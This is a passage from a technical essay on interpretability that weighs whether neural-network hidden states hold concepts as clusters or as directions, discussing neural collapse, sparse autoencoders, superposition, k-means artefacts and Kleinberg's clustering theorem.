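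Another of Elman's tests only partly answers the objection. He replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in a new set of sentences and did no further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, which Elman compares to a listener guessing a new word's meaning from its context. But training had never adjusted the connections from the input for "zog", so the word's position had to come from the words before it, the influence that worried Plate. Elman does not report clustering the states of an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the tree depended on learning.

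Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained the same kind of network on strings from a finite-state grammar. In such a grammar, the current state determines which symbols can come next. The network could learn to recognise valid strings perfectly, and cluster analyses showed that its hidden states encoded the parts of the path so far that were relevant to prediction. This result is closer than the noun and verb classes to the claim that clusters are concepts, because the states are grouped by what matters for the task.

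The Qwen run produced a modern counterpart to Elman's tree. It began with 64 clusters and kept splitting each one in two. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, groups and concepts. A cluster of verbs split much less cleanly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" all appearing on both sides of its first split. The method forced every split, and one person named the clusters by reading the examples.

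### Neural collapse

Image classifiers provide the clearest case of training that produces clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven datasets. They kept going long after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly. During this extra training, four things happened at the last layer:

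1. The hidden states of images in the same class gathered around their class mean, and the variation within each class shrank towards zero.
2. The class means became equally long and equally far apart, as measured from the overall mean. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean.
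4. The network's decision came down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues use the term "neural collapse" for the way a classifier's activations for examples of the same class converge during training. The training loss stays above zero even when every answer is right, and it keeps falling as the classes move apart. Differences between two photographs of dogs don't help lower the loss, so the network can discard them.

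In full neural collapse, the best k-means solution with as many clusters as classes (K = C) has one class in each cluster, and its centroids explain all of the variance. The fourth property of neural collapse is that the network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the activation, which is the assignment step of k-means. These clusters are real in three senses, since they are separated, match the labels and determine the output.

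However, people supplied the categories as training labels, so the network did not have to find its own. The clustering was also measured on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not hold on test images for ResNet18, a standard network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In several settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. This weakens Papyan and colleagues' suggestion that collapse helps a network generalise.

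*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes neural collapse as occurring in discriminative models, mainly classifiers. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) notes that predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per vocabulary token. But it lists four conditions that neural collapse normally requires, and language modelling meets none of them.

| Condition for collapse | Language modelling |
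|---|---|
| At most one more class than the hidden state has dimensions | The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens |
| Equally many examples of each class | A few tokens are very common and most are rare |
| Similar inputs have the same label | The same words can have different continuations |
| Training continues well past zero error | Training usually ends after a few passes at most, with many errors left |

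Wu and Papyan measured how far collapse goes anyway by training small transformers, from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. With larger models and longer training, the variation within each class fell, the class means spread more evenly, and the predictions agreed more often with the nearest class mean. The weight vectors did not line up more closely with the class means, so the third property did not develop in its original form. Collapse was partial even though the small vocabulary and up to ten passes through the data favoured it.

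These measurements are all from the top layer, where a class is the set of contexts that precede a particular token. Complete collapse would produce a cluster of contexts that precede "Museum", but no cluster for the medical "in". In the middle layers, where researchers usually look for concepts, the loss affects the hidden states only through the layers above, and nothing forces them towards the class means. A hidden state's nearest neighbours in these layers mostly come from other occurrences of the same word, whatever token follows.

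Ambiguous contexts also make it harder for clusters to be distinct. In TinyStories, a comma follows "Once upon a time" about three quarters of the time. Wu and Papyan cite work in which the means of examples with several labels settle at the average of the individual labels' means. If language models behave similarly, an ambiguous context belongs between clusters, and much of ordinary language is ambiguous in this way.

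### Clumps in language models

Direct evidence of clusters in language models came from a puzzle about the angles between hidden states. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the hidden states of randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, three early language models, point in similar directions. In GPT-2's last layer, their average cosine similarity was almost 1. The models seemed to squeeze all words into a narrow cone, which is hard to reconcile with how well they worked.

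*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that there is finer structure within the cone. It identified isolated clusters in the hidden states, as well as low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces with few directions of variation. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues) summarises the result as local isotropy, meaning that within a small enough part of the space, the vectors spread about evenly in all directions.

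Activations can lie in a cone and still form clusters. If we add 10 to the first coordinate of the four invented points for colour and language, they become (13, 1), (13, −1), (7, 1) and (7, −1). This shared offset raises the cosine of every pair to at least 0.96, but the red and blue points are as far apart as before.

Later work supports Cai and colleagues' finding of clusters better than their finding of isotropy. *IsoScore* (2021) repeated some of their experiments with a different measure and found that the models use even fewer dimensions than earlier studies had suggested. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that strict isotropy requires the absence of clusters, so a space with isolated clusters can be isotropic only within them. Whether it is isotropic there depends on the model. After researchers group the hidden states with k-means and subtract each cluster's mean,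 those of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa are almost isotropic, but GPT-2's are still far from it.

Cai and colleagues' study, which *Less is More* (2025) describes as an early, qualitative analysis, provides evidence that the clusters are separated. Other researchers have asked human annotators what BERT's clusters mean.

### A concept as a neighbourhood of clusters

Shafran and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues' clusters among their reasons for fitting mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the resulting regions were narrow, like the one for "National", and others covered a broad theme such as films. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as the number of components increased, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 components. In one example, happiness and surprise have separate but nearby regions, which together with their neighbours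 cover emotions in general. Shafran and colleagues therefore suggest that a concept may be a group of nearby regions rather than a single one.

To test this, they took 670 components from their 8,000-component mixtures and found the three components with the nearest centroids to each. They gave a language model, gpt-5-mini, typical texts for all four and asked how many of the three neighbours shared the original component's theme. At least one neighbour shared it for 61% of the components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

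Overall, about 39% of neighbours shared the theme. If each neighbour had that chance independently, 23% of components would have no matching neighbour and 6% would have three. Instead, 39% had none and 20% had three. Components with related themes thus seem to gather in some parts of the space, while many others have no related components nearby.

The result lacks a comparison with randomly chosen components. A lenient judge, or themes as broad as "technical writing", would also produce matches between distant regions. The 61% is hard to interpret without the match rate for random components, though 20% with three matches would be surprising if the themes were specific and the components unrelated.

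Even a large gap over chance on the neighbour test would not show that the network has categories where the algorithm drew its borders. If meaning varied smoothly across the space, with no natural borders, an algorithm that cut the space into 8,000 pieces would still put similar texts in adjacent pieces, just as neighbouring squares on a map tend to have similar weather. The test is still good evidence that distance tracks meaning.

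Moving from single clusters to neighbourhoods also makes the view harder to refute. If a concept had to be one cluster, finding emotions in five clusters would count against the view, but now those five count as a constellation. Combining one component with any selection of its ten nearest neighbours gives 1,024 possible neighbourhoods, or about 8 million across 8,000 components, allowing for some duplicates. Someone who searches them all for a match to a given label may well find one by luck.

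Researchers can limit that freedom by fixing the rule for drawing neighbourhoods before they look at any labels, then testing the match on new text. They could also compare the score with the scores of equally large sets of random components and of neighbourhoods in an untrained network, which would show how much of it comes from choice and how much from the text itself. They could also let hidden states belong to no cluster, which is one reason *transformers resist their own architecture* uses HDBSCAN.

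With a fixed rule, the claim excludes some concepts. In the four-point example with K = 4, the two French clusters are at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), a distance of 6 apart, but each has an English cluster only 2 away. Any neighbourhood drawn by distance that contains both French clusters therefore also contains an English one. Sentence position was a concept of this kind in Elman's network. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence formed one group and those at the end formed another, and "girl" showed much the same pattern, so sentence position has no region of its own in the tree. Elman observed that two occurrences of one word stood in the same spatial relation as the corresponding occurrences of another, which makes position a shared direction of displacement.

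## The case that concepts are directions, which clusters mix together

In Elman's network, sentence position shifted the hidden states of many words in the same way, and no cluster corresponded to it. Many interpretability researchers think that most concepts work this way, with each hidden state representing many concepts at once, each as a direction with a strength. If so, a method that assigns the whole hidden state to one cluster records only the strongest of those concepts and mixes the rest together.

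### Features as directions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is based on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use almost-orthogonal directions to represent more of these features than the space has dimensions.

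Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the first hypothesis as a sum. If several features are present with values f₁, f₂ and so on, and each has a direction Wᵢ, the hidden state is

h = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …

The network may compute the values from the text in a complicated way, but the step from values to hidden state has to be linear. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if the same displacement represented gender for many words. Elhage and colleagues expect such sums because most of a network's computation is linear. A later layer can read a feature from the sum with a single dot product.

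They also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The four invented points for colour and language illustrate this because a dictionary of attributes and a dictionary of combinations each rebuilt them exactly.

To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and recover it:

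h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When a network has five features to store in two dimensions, how many it stores depends on how often the features are active. If they are active most of the time, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is rarely active, it stores all five, in directions that are no longer at right angles.

Superposition makes features interfere with one another. Suppose five features have directions spaced 72° apart, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the remaining two read −0.81. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU sets the other four readings to zero. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel because they point in nearly opposite directions, and each reads only 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62.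 After the offset and ReLU, only feature 2 has a nonzero reading, so superposition works only if features are seldom active together.

These networks were tiny and their data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear what carries over to real models. Templeton and colleagues provide evidence from a large model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on its middle layer, using only text. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it. Many other features each respond to a single concept in several languages.

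A picture of the bridge and an English sentence about it have little else in common, so their hidden states could lie far apart overall, and clustering by distance would then separate them. A direction can still pick out what they share. However, Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge example partly because it was easy to interpret.

### Counting combinations

The main argument against clusters is that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of concepts. If a hidden state records m independent yes/no concepts, there are 2ᵐ possible combinations. A partition needs 2ᵐ cells to separate them all, while a dictionary needs only about m directions, one for each concept. For twenty concepts, that is more than a million cells compared with about 20 directions.

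Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, make the same argument about learning algorithms in general. The number of regions that clustering algorithms and Gaussian mixtures can distinguish grows in proportion to their number of parameters. In sparse codes, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of active features, because each feature's parameters apply to many inputs that are not close to one another.

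Finding directions also takes less data than finding clusters. If 100 million hidden states were spread evenly over every combination of twenty concepts, each either present or absent, there would be about 95 examples of each combination. But any one concept would be present in about 50 million examples, all of which could be used to find its direction.

A clustering with fewer cells has to leave out some concepts. Suppose each concept shifts the hidden state by plus or minus some weight along its own axis, so it contributes the square of its weight to the variance. If three concepts have weight 3 and seven have weight 1, the total variance is 3 × 9 + 7 × 1 = 34. Eight clusters that split on the three heavy concepts explain 27 of the 34, or 79%, and contain no information about the other seven concepts. Separating each further concept doubles the number of clusters.

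However, many of the combinations counted in this argument never occur. A token can't be both "in" and "National", so representing these words takes no more clusters than directions. Bengio and colleagues also list natural clustering as a reasonable assumption about data, meaning that different categories lie on separate surfaces with few examples between them. Their case for sparse codes applies to concepts that vary independently, and a network may well have both these and concepts that exclude each other.

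*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition, in which features combine freely, from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The two compete for the same space. With m neurons that are either on or off, a network can represent m features in every combination, or up to 2ᵐ features if only one occurs at a time. A network that relies heavily on superposition therefore needs most combinations to be rare. This complicates the case for directions, because a partition would then need fewer clusters.

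Limiting how many features can be active at once doesn't reduce the number of possible combinations enough to remove the objection. If a network has 100 features and exactly three are active at a time, there are 161,700 possible sets of active features, compared with 100 directions.

Olah also gives a reason not to accept every direction that a probe finds as a feature. A network might have a separate neuron for each coloured shape, such as a red circle or a blue square. A linear probe could then detect red by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes, even though the network has no feature for red. Likewise, if a probe detected "medical text" in Qwen, we still wouldn't know whether Qwen has one medical direction or many medical categories.

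### The weaker colour in Rumbelow's prompts

Rumbelow accepts the objection for her own method, exemplar partitioning (EP). With a loose threshold, a region collects hidden states that share their heaviest feature. Tightening the threshold splits regions along lighter and lighter features, multiplying the number of regions each time. EP separates a feature that is always light only after it has separated all the heavier ones, and even then each resulting region represents a combination of features.

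Rumbelow's two-colour prompts, such as "40 (blue) red", show this happening in Gemma-2-2B. The prompts covered all six ordered pairs of different colours from red, blue and yellow, with 50 prompts for each pair. Rumbelow recorded the hidden state at the last token, then measured how closely the regions matched groupings by final colour and by ordered pair, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

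| Number of regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 |

With three regions, EP recovered the final colour perfectly. The 0.567 in the same row is exactly the score that a perfect grouping by final colour gets against the six pairs, so it doesn't show that EP had begun to find the pairs. A separate search at a finer threshold found six regions, one for each pair, and even finer thresholds only broke up the pairs.

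None of these settings grouped the prompts by the colour in brackets. In a second version, with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse setting gave two regions, one for each final colour (red or blue), and the finer setting gave four, one for each pair of colours. The finer setting split both the red and blue regions by whether yellow was present, but neither setting put all the prompts containing yellow in a single region.

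The distances still contained information about the bracketed colour. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always matched the final colour, the second nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the absent colour. Keeping all the distances therefore loses less information than keeping only the cluster number. But the test was easy, since only two colours remained once the final one was known. It also worked because each bracketed colour was the final colour in other prompts and so had a region to be near, unlike yellow in the second version.

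### Does reconstruction favour directions?

If hidden states are sums of directions, SAEs should reconstruct them more accurately than clusters do. SAEs usually are more accurate, but by less than you might expect from the counting argument.

An informal experiment compared k-means with SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 512-dimensional hidden states. It used as many clusters as the SAEs had features, roughly 4,000 or 16,000. A single active cluster initially appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which SAEs matched only with more than 100 active features. A reader who tried to reproduce the result got 60%, or 72% with the original code, and suspected an error in the formula for variance explained.

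The correction lowered the range to 72–87%. The simplest SAEs score about the same, but better SAE designs often reach 90% or more. A replication on GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters gave about 87% for k-means and about 95% for an SAE with 32 active features.

On GPT-2, the SAE explains eight percentage points more of the variance than the clusters do, cutting the unexplained share from 13% to 5%. But it also uses a much longer description of each activation, since specifying which 32 of its 3,072 features are active takes about 250 bits and specifying a cluster takes about 12. That extra length should lower the SAE's error whether or not its directions are the ones the network uses.

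The experiment also produced a tentative result on random data, where k-means again explained 70–85% of the variance. Nobody had checked the code for that run, so the number is weak evidence. Whether it is even possible depends on what kind of random data was involved. For Gaussian data that spread equally in d directions, K clusters can explain at most this share of the variance of new points:

1 − K^(−2/d)

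With 16,384 clusters, the limit is 3.7% for 512 directions but rises to 80% when only 12 directions contain all the variance. K-means can therefore score highly on random data if a few directions dominate, as they often do in hidden states. If the result on random data holds up, the 72–87% on Pythia may mostly reflect those dominant directions and would not be evidence of separate groups.

SAEs need a similar control. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides one, although its data are numerical summaries of satellite observations, not the hidden states of a language model. It compares ordinary SAEs with a version whose dictionary is frozen rather than learned from the data. With 16 active features, the ordinary SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained in one dataset and 8.4% in another, while the frozen version left 22% and 47%. Learning the directions clearly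 helped, but the frozen dictionary still explained 78% of the variance in the first dataset, so a high percentage of explained variance is poor evidence on its own that an SAE has found concepts.

Percentages from different models are also hard to compare. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet with fewer than 300 active features per token. This is lower than the k-means figure for Pythia, but the models, layers and data all differ, so the gap is not evidence that clusters describe hidden states better.

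Shafran and colleagues compared a published SAE, their mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) and k-means on the same 10 million hidden states from Wikipedia text. They measured each method's mean squared error, so lower numbers are better. The columns for MFA and k-means give the error at 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 / 0.896 / 0.800 | 1.530 / 1.265 / 1.104 |
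| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 / 4.678 / 4.477 | 7.629 / 6.622 / 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 / 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.007 / 0.006 / 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 / 0.051 / 0.045 | 0.086 / 0.074 / 0.066 |

In Shafran and colleagues' results, the SAEs have lower error in eight of the twelve comparisons with MFA and nine of the twelve with k-means, although the paper says they have lower error in all settings. The exceptions are at layer 8 of Llama, where all three MFAs and all three k-means runs have lower error than the SAE, and at layer 18 of Gemma, where the largest MFA does.

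The result for layer 8 of Llama looks suspicious. The SAE's error there is more than three times that of k-means with 1,000 clusters, the crudest method in the table. This seems more likely to come from a mismatch between that SAE and the data, such as a difference in scaling, than from clusters suddenly working better, but we can't tell from the table.

The comparison at layer 18 of Gemma is more informative. An MFA with 8,000 components stores 88,000 vectors (one centroid and ten local directions per component), while the SAE's dictionary has about 65,000. Their errors differ by less than 2%. An MFA with 32,000 components has a slightly lower error than the SAE, but it stores 352,000 vectors. At layer 6, even this larger MFA has an error 35% higher than the SAE's.

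Much of MFA's accuracy comes from directions. At equal size, k-means, which has no local directions, has 1.3 to 1.5 times MFA's error. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining clusters with directions. Dividing GPT-2's hidden states into 256 clusters and keeping the 16 directions of greatest spread in each captured 84.0% of the variance in new data, compared with 74.5% for a single set of 256 directions applied everywhere. The local version describes each state with 16 coordinates and a cluster number instead of 256 coordinates. It has far more directions to store, but its success suggests that different parts of the space vary in different ways.

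In Rumbelow's results, an EP dictionary with only 203 regions and no local directions explained 50–53% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, leaving about half unexplained. Each region rebuilds a hidden state from one scaled direction.

None of these comparisons can show what form concepts take. An SAE can reconstruct well-separated clusters by giving each its own direction, and enough clusters can approximate any sum of directions. Low reconstruction error shows that a description keeps most of the information in the hidden states, but the units of that description may not be ones the network uses.

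### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts do not fit along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the definition of a feature to cover several dimensions and uses SAEs to search for features that do not split into simpler ones. It finds that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the months of the year.

A day's place on such a circle takes two numbers. If we count Monday as day 0, day d sits at

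(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7)

Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62 as their first coordinate, so that direction alone doesn't distinguish them. The second coordinate is different for each day, but Monday's value falls between Thursday's and Friday's. Neither coordinate is a concept people would recognise. Moving two days forward is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B compute with their circles when they add days or months, for example to work out what day comes two days after Saturday.

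*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports more such shapes at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ages, temperatures and years lie along smooth curves. Colours form a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness is another dimension. When researchers moved a hidden state gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually.

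A circle lies in a plane, so a small, fixed group of SAE features could represent all of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested five SAE designs on these shapes, with 64 to 256 active features, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Every design spread each shape over many partly redundant features, more than its number of dimensions requires.

The features tended to respond to short stretches of a shape. For years, some were active every tenth year, in step with the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, a different feature was strongest around each day. An SAE can therefore cut a continuous concept into pieces much as k-means does, even though it describes hidden states as sums. Many ways of making the cuts are equally good, which may help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different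 features.

These findings weaken the claim that every concept is a single direction, but they do less to support the claim that every concept is a cluster. For temperatures or years, a cluster boundary is as arbitrary as the edge of an SAE feature. The same study still models a hidden state as a sum of points, each from a different shape in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every shape is a straight ray.

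The counting argument also applies to such sums. If a hidden state records a day of the week and ten independent yes/no concepts, a partition needs 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 regions to separate every combination, while a sum needs one plane for the days and ten directions for the other concepts. An MFA could use seven regions, one for each day, and represent the other concepts with ten local directions in each region. But each of those concepts, like language in the four-point example, would then have a separate direction in every region, with nothing linking the seven directions.

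## The case that the method creates the clusters

The two previous views disagree about whether a network's concepts are regions or directions, but both assume that the network has such units and that a good method can find them. Sceptics suspect instead that the algorithm creates the boundaries between clusters, and that people then see a concept in each cluster because nearby hidden states come from similar text.

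### Clusters on a line that has none

K-means returns K clusters whatever the data look like. Suppose that hidden states lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gaps and no crowded stretches. Their variance is 1/12. If k-means cuts the line into K equal pieces, the variance within each piece is 1/(12K²), so the clusters explain this share of the total:

1 − 1/K²

The figure is 75% with two clusters, 89% with three and 99% with ten. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the algorithm had found ten tight groups.

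The solution is also unique. A piece of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the total squared distance, so if the pieces start out equal, lengthening one adds more than shortening another removes. Pieces of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, explain only 72% of the variance. Lloyd's algorithm reaches the same clusters from every seed, because it stops only when each border lies midway between two centroids and each centroid lies in the middle of its piece, which forces neighbouring pieces to have the same length.

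These clusters could also be easy to name. If the curve of temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B were a straight, evenly filled line, four clusters would divide it into cold, cool, warm and hot. The clusters might match weather labels, and moving a hidden state from one centroid to another might change the model's answers. They would clearly fail only one of the five senses of "real", separation.

K-means also divides other shapes that have no groups. With K = 2, it cuts a single bell curve at its mean and explains 64% of the variance. On an evenly filled circle, every rotation of the best cut is equally good, so different seeds would give different clusters, unlike on the line, even though neither shape has groups.

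### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, stated three simple properties that a clustering rule should have and proved that no rule has all of them. A rule here is anything that takes the distances between points and divides the points into clusters.

1. *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
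2. *Richness*: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances produces it.
3. *Consistency*: moving points in the same cluster closer together, and points in different clusters further apart, doesn't change the clusters.

Richness means that some set of distances A makes the rule put all the points in one cluster, and another set B makes it put each point in its own cluster. If we multiply A by a large enough number, every distance in it will exceed the corresponding distance in B. Scale invariance requires the rule to still return one cluster. But the enlarged distances are also B with every distance increased, so consistency requires the rule to keep each point in its own cluster. No rule can therefore satisfy all three conditions.

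K-means lacks richness because it always returns K clusters. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) notes that k-means also violates consistency, so it still fails Kleinberg's axioms when richness is weakened to fix the number of clusters.

Most replies to the theorem attribute the impossibility to the consistency requirement. Suppose the points in one cluster move into two tight groups, while the distance between the groups stays the same. No distance within the cluster has grown, so consistency requires the same clustering, even though the data now seem to have one more cluster. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David give an example in which changes that consistency permits turn data with six good clusters into data that three clusters fit better. They argue that the impossibility comes largely from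 asking for a rule that picks the best clustering. If we instead ask for a measure that scores any proposed clustering, versions of all three properties are compatible.

One of their measures, the relative margin, divides each point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest and averages the results. Lower is better. K-means returns two clusters both on the evenly filled line and on a line where the points fill only the first and last tenths. With the centroids as centres, the average is 0.29 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second.

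Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, keep the idea of a best clustering but require consistency only when the natural number of clusters stays the same. They prove that k-means then has all three properties if the clusters are similar in size and well separated, with every point more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) restores the original properties for k-means in a similar way, but acknowledges that the gaps it needs are very large.

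The theorem is therefore weak evidence against any particular cluster. It shows only that no rule can satisfy three demands at once, one of which is questionable, not that groups in data are imaginary. But the guarantees for k-means assume large gaps between groups, and whether hidden states have gaps is disputed. On the evenly filled line, a point on the border between two clusters is equally far from both centres. Cohen-Addad and colleagues' rule for the natural number of clusters also fails on this line. It gives two because it selects the number with the largest proportional drop in error and excludes one in advance.

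### Kolen's objection to extracted states

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* made a similar charge against neural network research in 1994. Researchers had begun to cluster the hidden states of recurrent networks and treat each cluster as one state of a finite-state machine. Kolen cites Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' work on artificial grammars as one example.

In the theory of such machines, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Hidden states can be close together without meeting this condition. Kolen built a recurrent network with three state units that output A or B, depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. At first they all gave the same output, but at the seventh step some gave A and others gave B. By the fiftieth step, they had spread across the network's whole range of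 states.

Anyone who treated the original ball as a single state would conclude that the network's later outputs were partly random, although its rule was fully deterministic. Smaller clusters would delay the split but not prevent it.

His other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right and writes down a letter. The record alternates between runs of r and runs of l, whose lengths differ by at most one. If we collect these runs from wheels turning at many speeds, a context-free grammar can describe them, but a finite-state machine can't, because it would need to count without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion appears more computationally complex, because describing the runs now takes a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar.

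Kolen accepts that clustering works for feed-forward networks because each layer keeps neighbouring points together. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so small differences have fewer steps in which to grow than in a recurrent network that runs indefinitely. But the wheel example doesn't depend on such growth, and it applies wherever a researcher divides a continuous quantity into regions and draws conclusions from their sequence.

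Some recurrent networks do have discrete states. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent a finite-state machine's states as regions, though they can also learn languages that no finite-state machine can process. In *Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer build clustering into the network because they assume the task requires a finite set of states. The clusters affect that network's computation, but they are there by design. Kolen does not object to extracting a finite-state machine for practical use and then discarding the network. That aim is constructive in Hennig's sense and requires no claim about how the network works.

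### A continuum in a radio receiver

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for clusters in the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals, and found what appears to be a continuum (*Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*). For each signal, they summarised the activations of a whole layer. They then grouped the summaries with HDBSCAN, which can leave points unassigned to any cluster.

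With the settings recommended in earlier work, HDBSCAN left 59–97% of the signals unclustered, and the share rose as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 40,000 signals. When Tuononen and colleagues tuned the settings to leave out as few signals as possible, HDBSCAN put nearly all of them in one large cluster. Two measures of cluster quality stayed near zero. A two-dimensional map of the data showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio (the signal's strength relative to background noise). This makes physical sense, because conventional receivers also adapt gradually as a signal gets noisier. K-means would have cut the band into K pieces, which a researcher could have named "clear signal", "weak signal" and so on.

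The low clustering rate alone is weak evidence of a continuum. In the same study, the method left 73–95% of photographs unclustered in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on separate classes. When the researchers ran HDBSCAN on the receiver's raw activations, it left every signal unclustered, probably because density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. These results are also a reason to be cautious about the 77.1% of reasoning sentences that HDBSCAN left unclustered in Okcu and colleagues' study.

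The orderly band is stronger evidence because it shows what the receiver has instead of groups. But the map comes from UMAP, a method for flattening high-dimensional data that can distort the data's shape, and Tuononen and colleagues got erratic results when they used UMAP to prepare data for clustering. The signal-to-noise ratio is also a continuous property of the input, so some of the band's smoothness may come from the signals rather than from anything the network learned.

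### What sparse autoencoders assume

The same objection applies to SAEs, since each design assumes something about the shape of a concept. Hindupur and colleagues tested those assumptions on artificial data where they knew the concepts' locations. In one test, each concept was a cloud of points in the plane. A straight line could separate each cloud far from the origin from the rest, but no line could do so for the clouds closer in. They scored each feature by F1, which combines how many of a concept's points the feature responds to with how rarely it responds to other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect 1 on a separable cloud but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one.

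A different test used five clouds that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance in a cloud only once it had more active features than the cloud had dimensions. An SAE with just enough active features for the simplest concept would therefore reconstruct the others poorly.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, called SpaDE, that determines which features are active by measuring distances to learned points. It scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cloud. But the clouds were also separated by distance, so the test suited SpaDE's assumption. Its codes even split one cloud into two subgroups. The researchers argue that every encoder favours some arrangement of concepts and that theirs favours something close to clusters. They do not present SpaDE as the best choice for all data.

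### Dictionaries with random parts

If an SAE's results come largely from its assumptions, it may perform well even when part of it is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in two ways. They first made artificial activations with 100 dimensions by adding together about 20 at a time of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE room for exactly 3,200 features and set the average number of active features to the correct value.

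When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well while finding almost none of the directions that generated it, although TopK's success shows that this failure isn't inevitable.

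They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states and held one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. Freezing the decoder fixes the directions at random but lets the SAE learn when to use each one. Freezing the encoder does roughly the reverse. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting position stays at or above 0.8.

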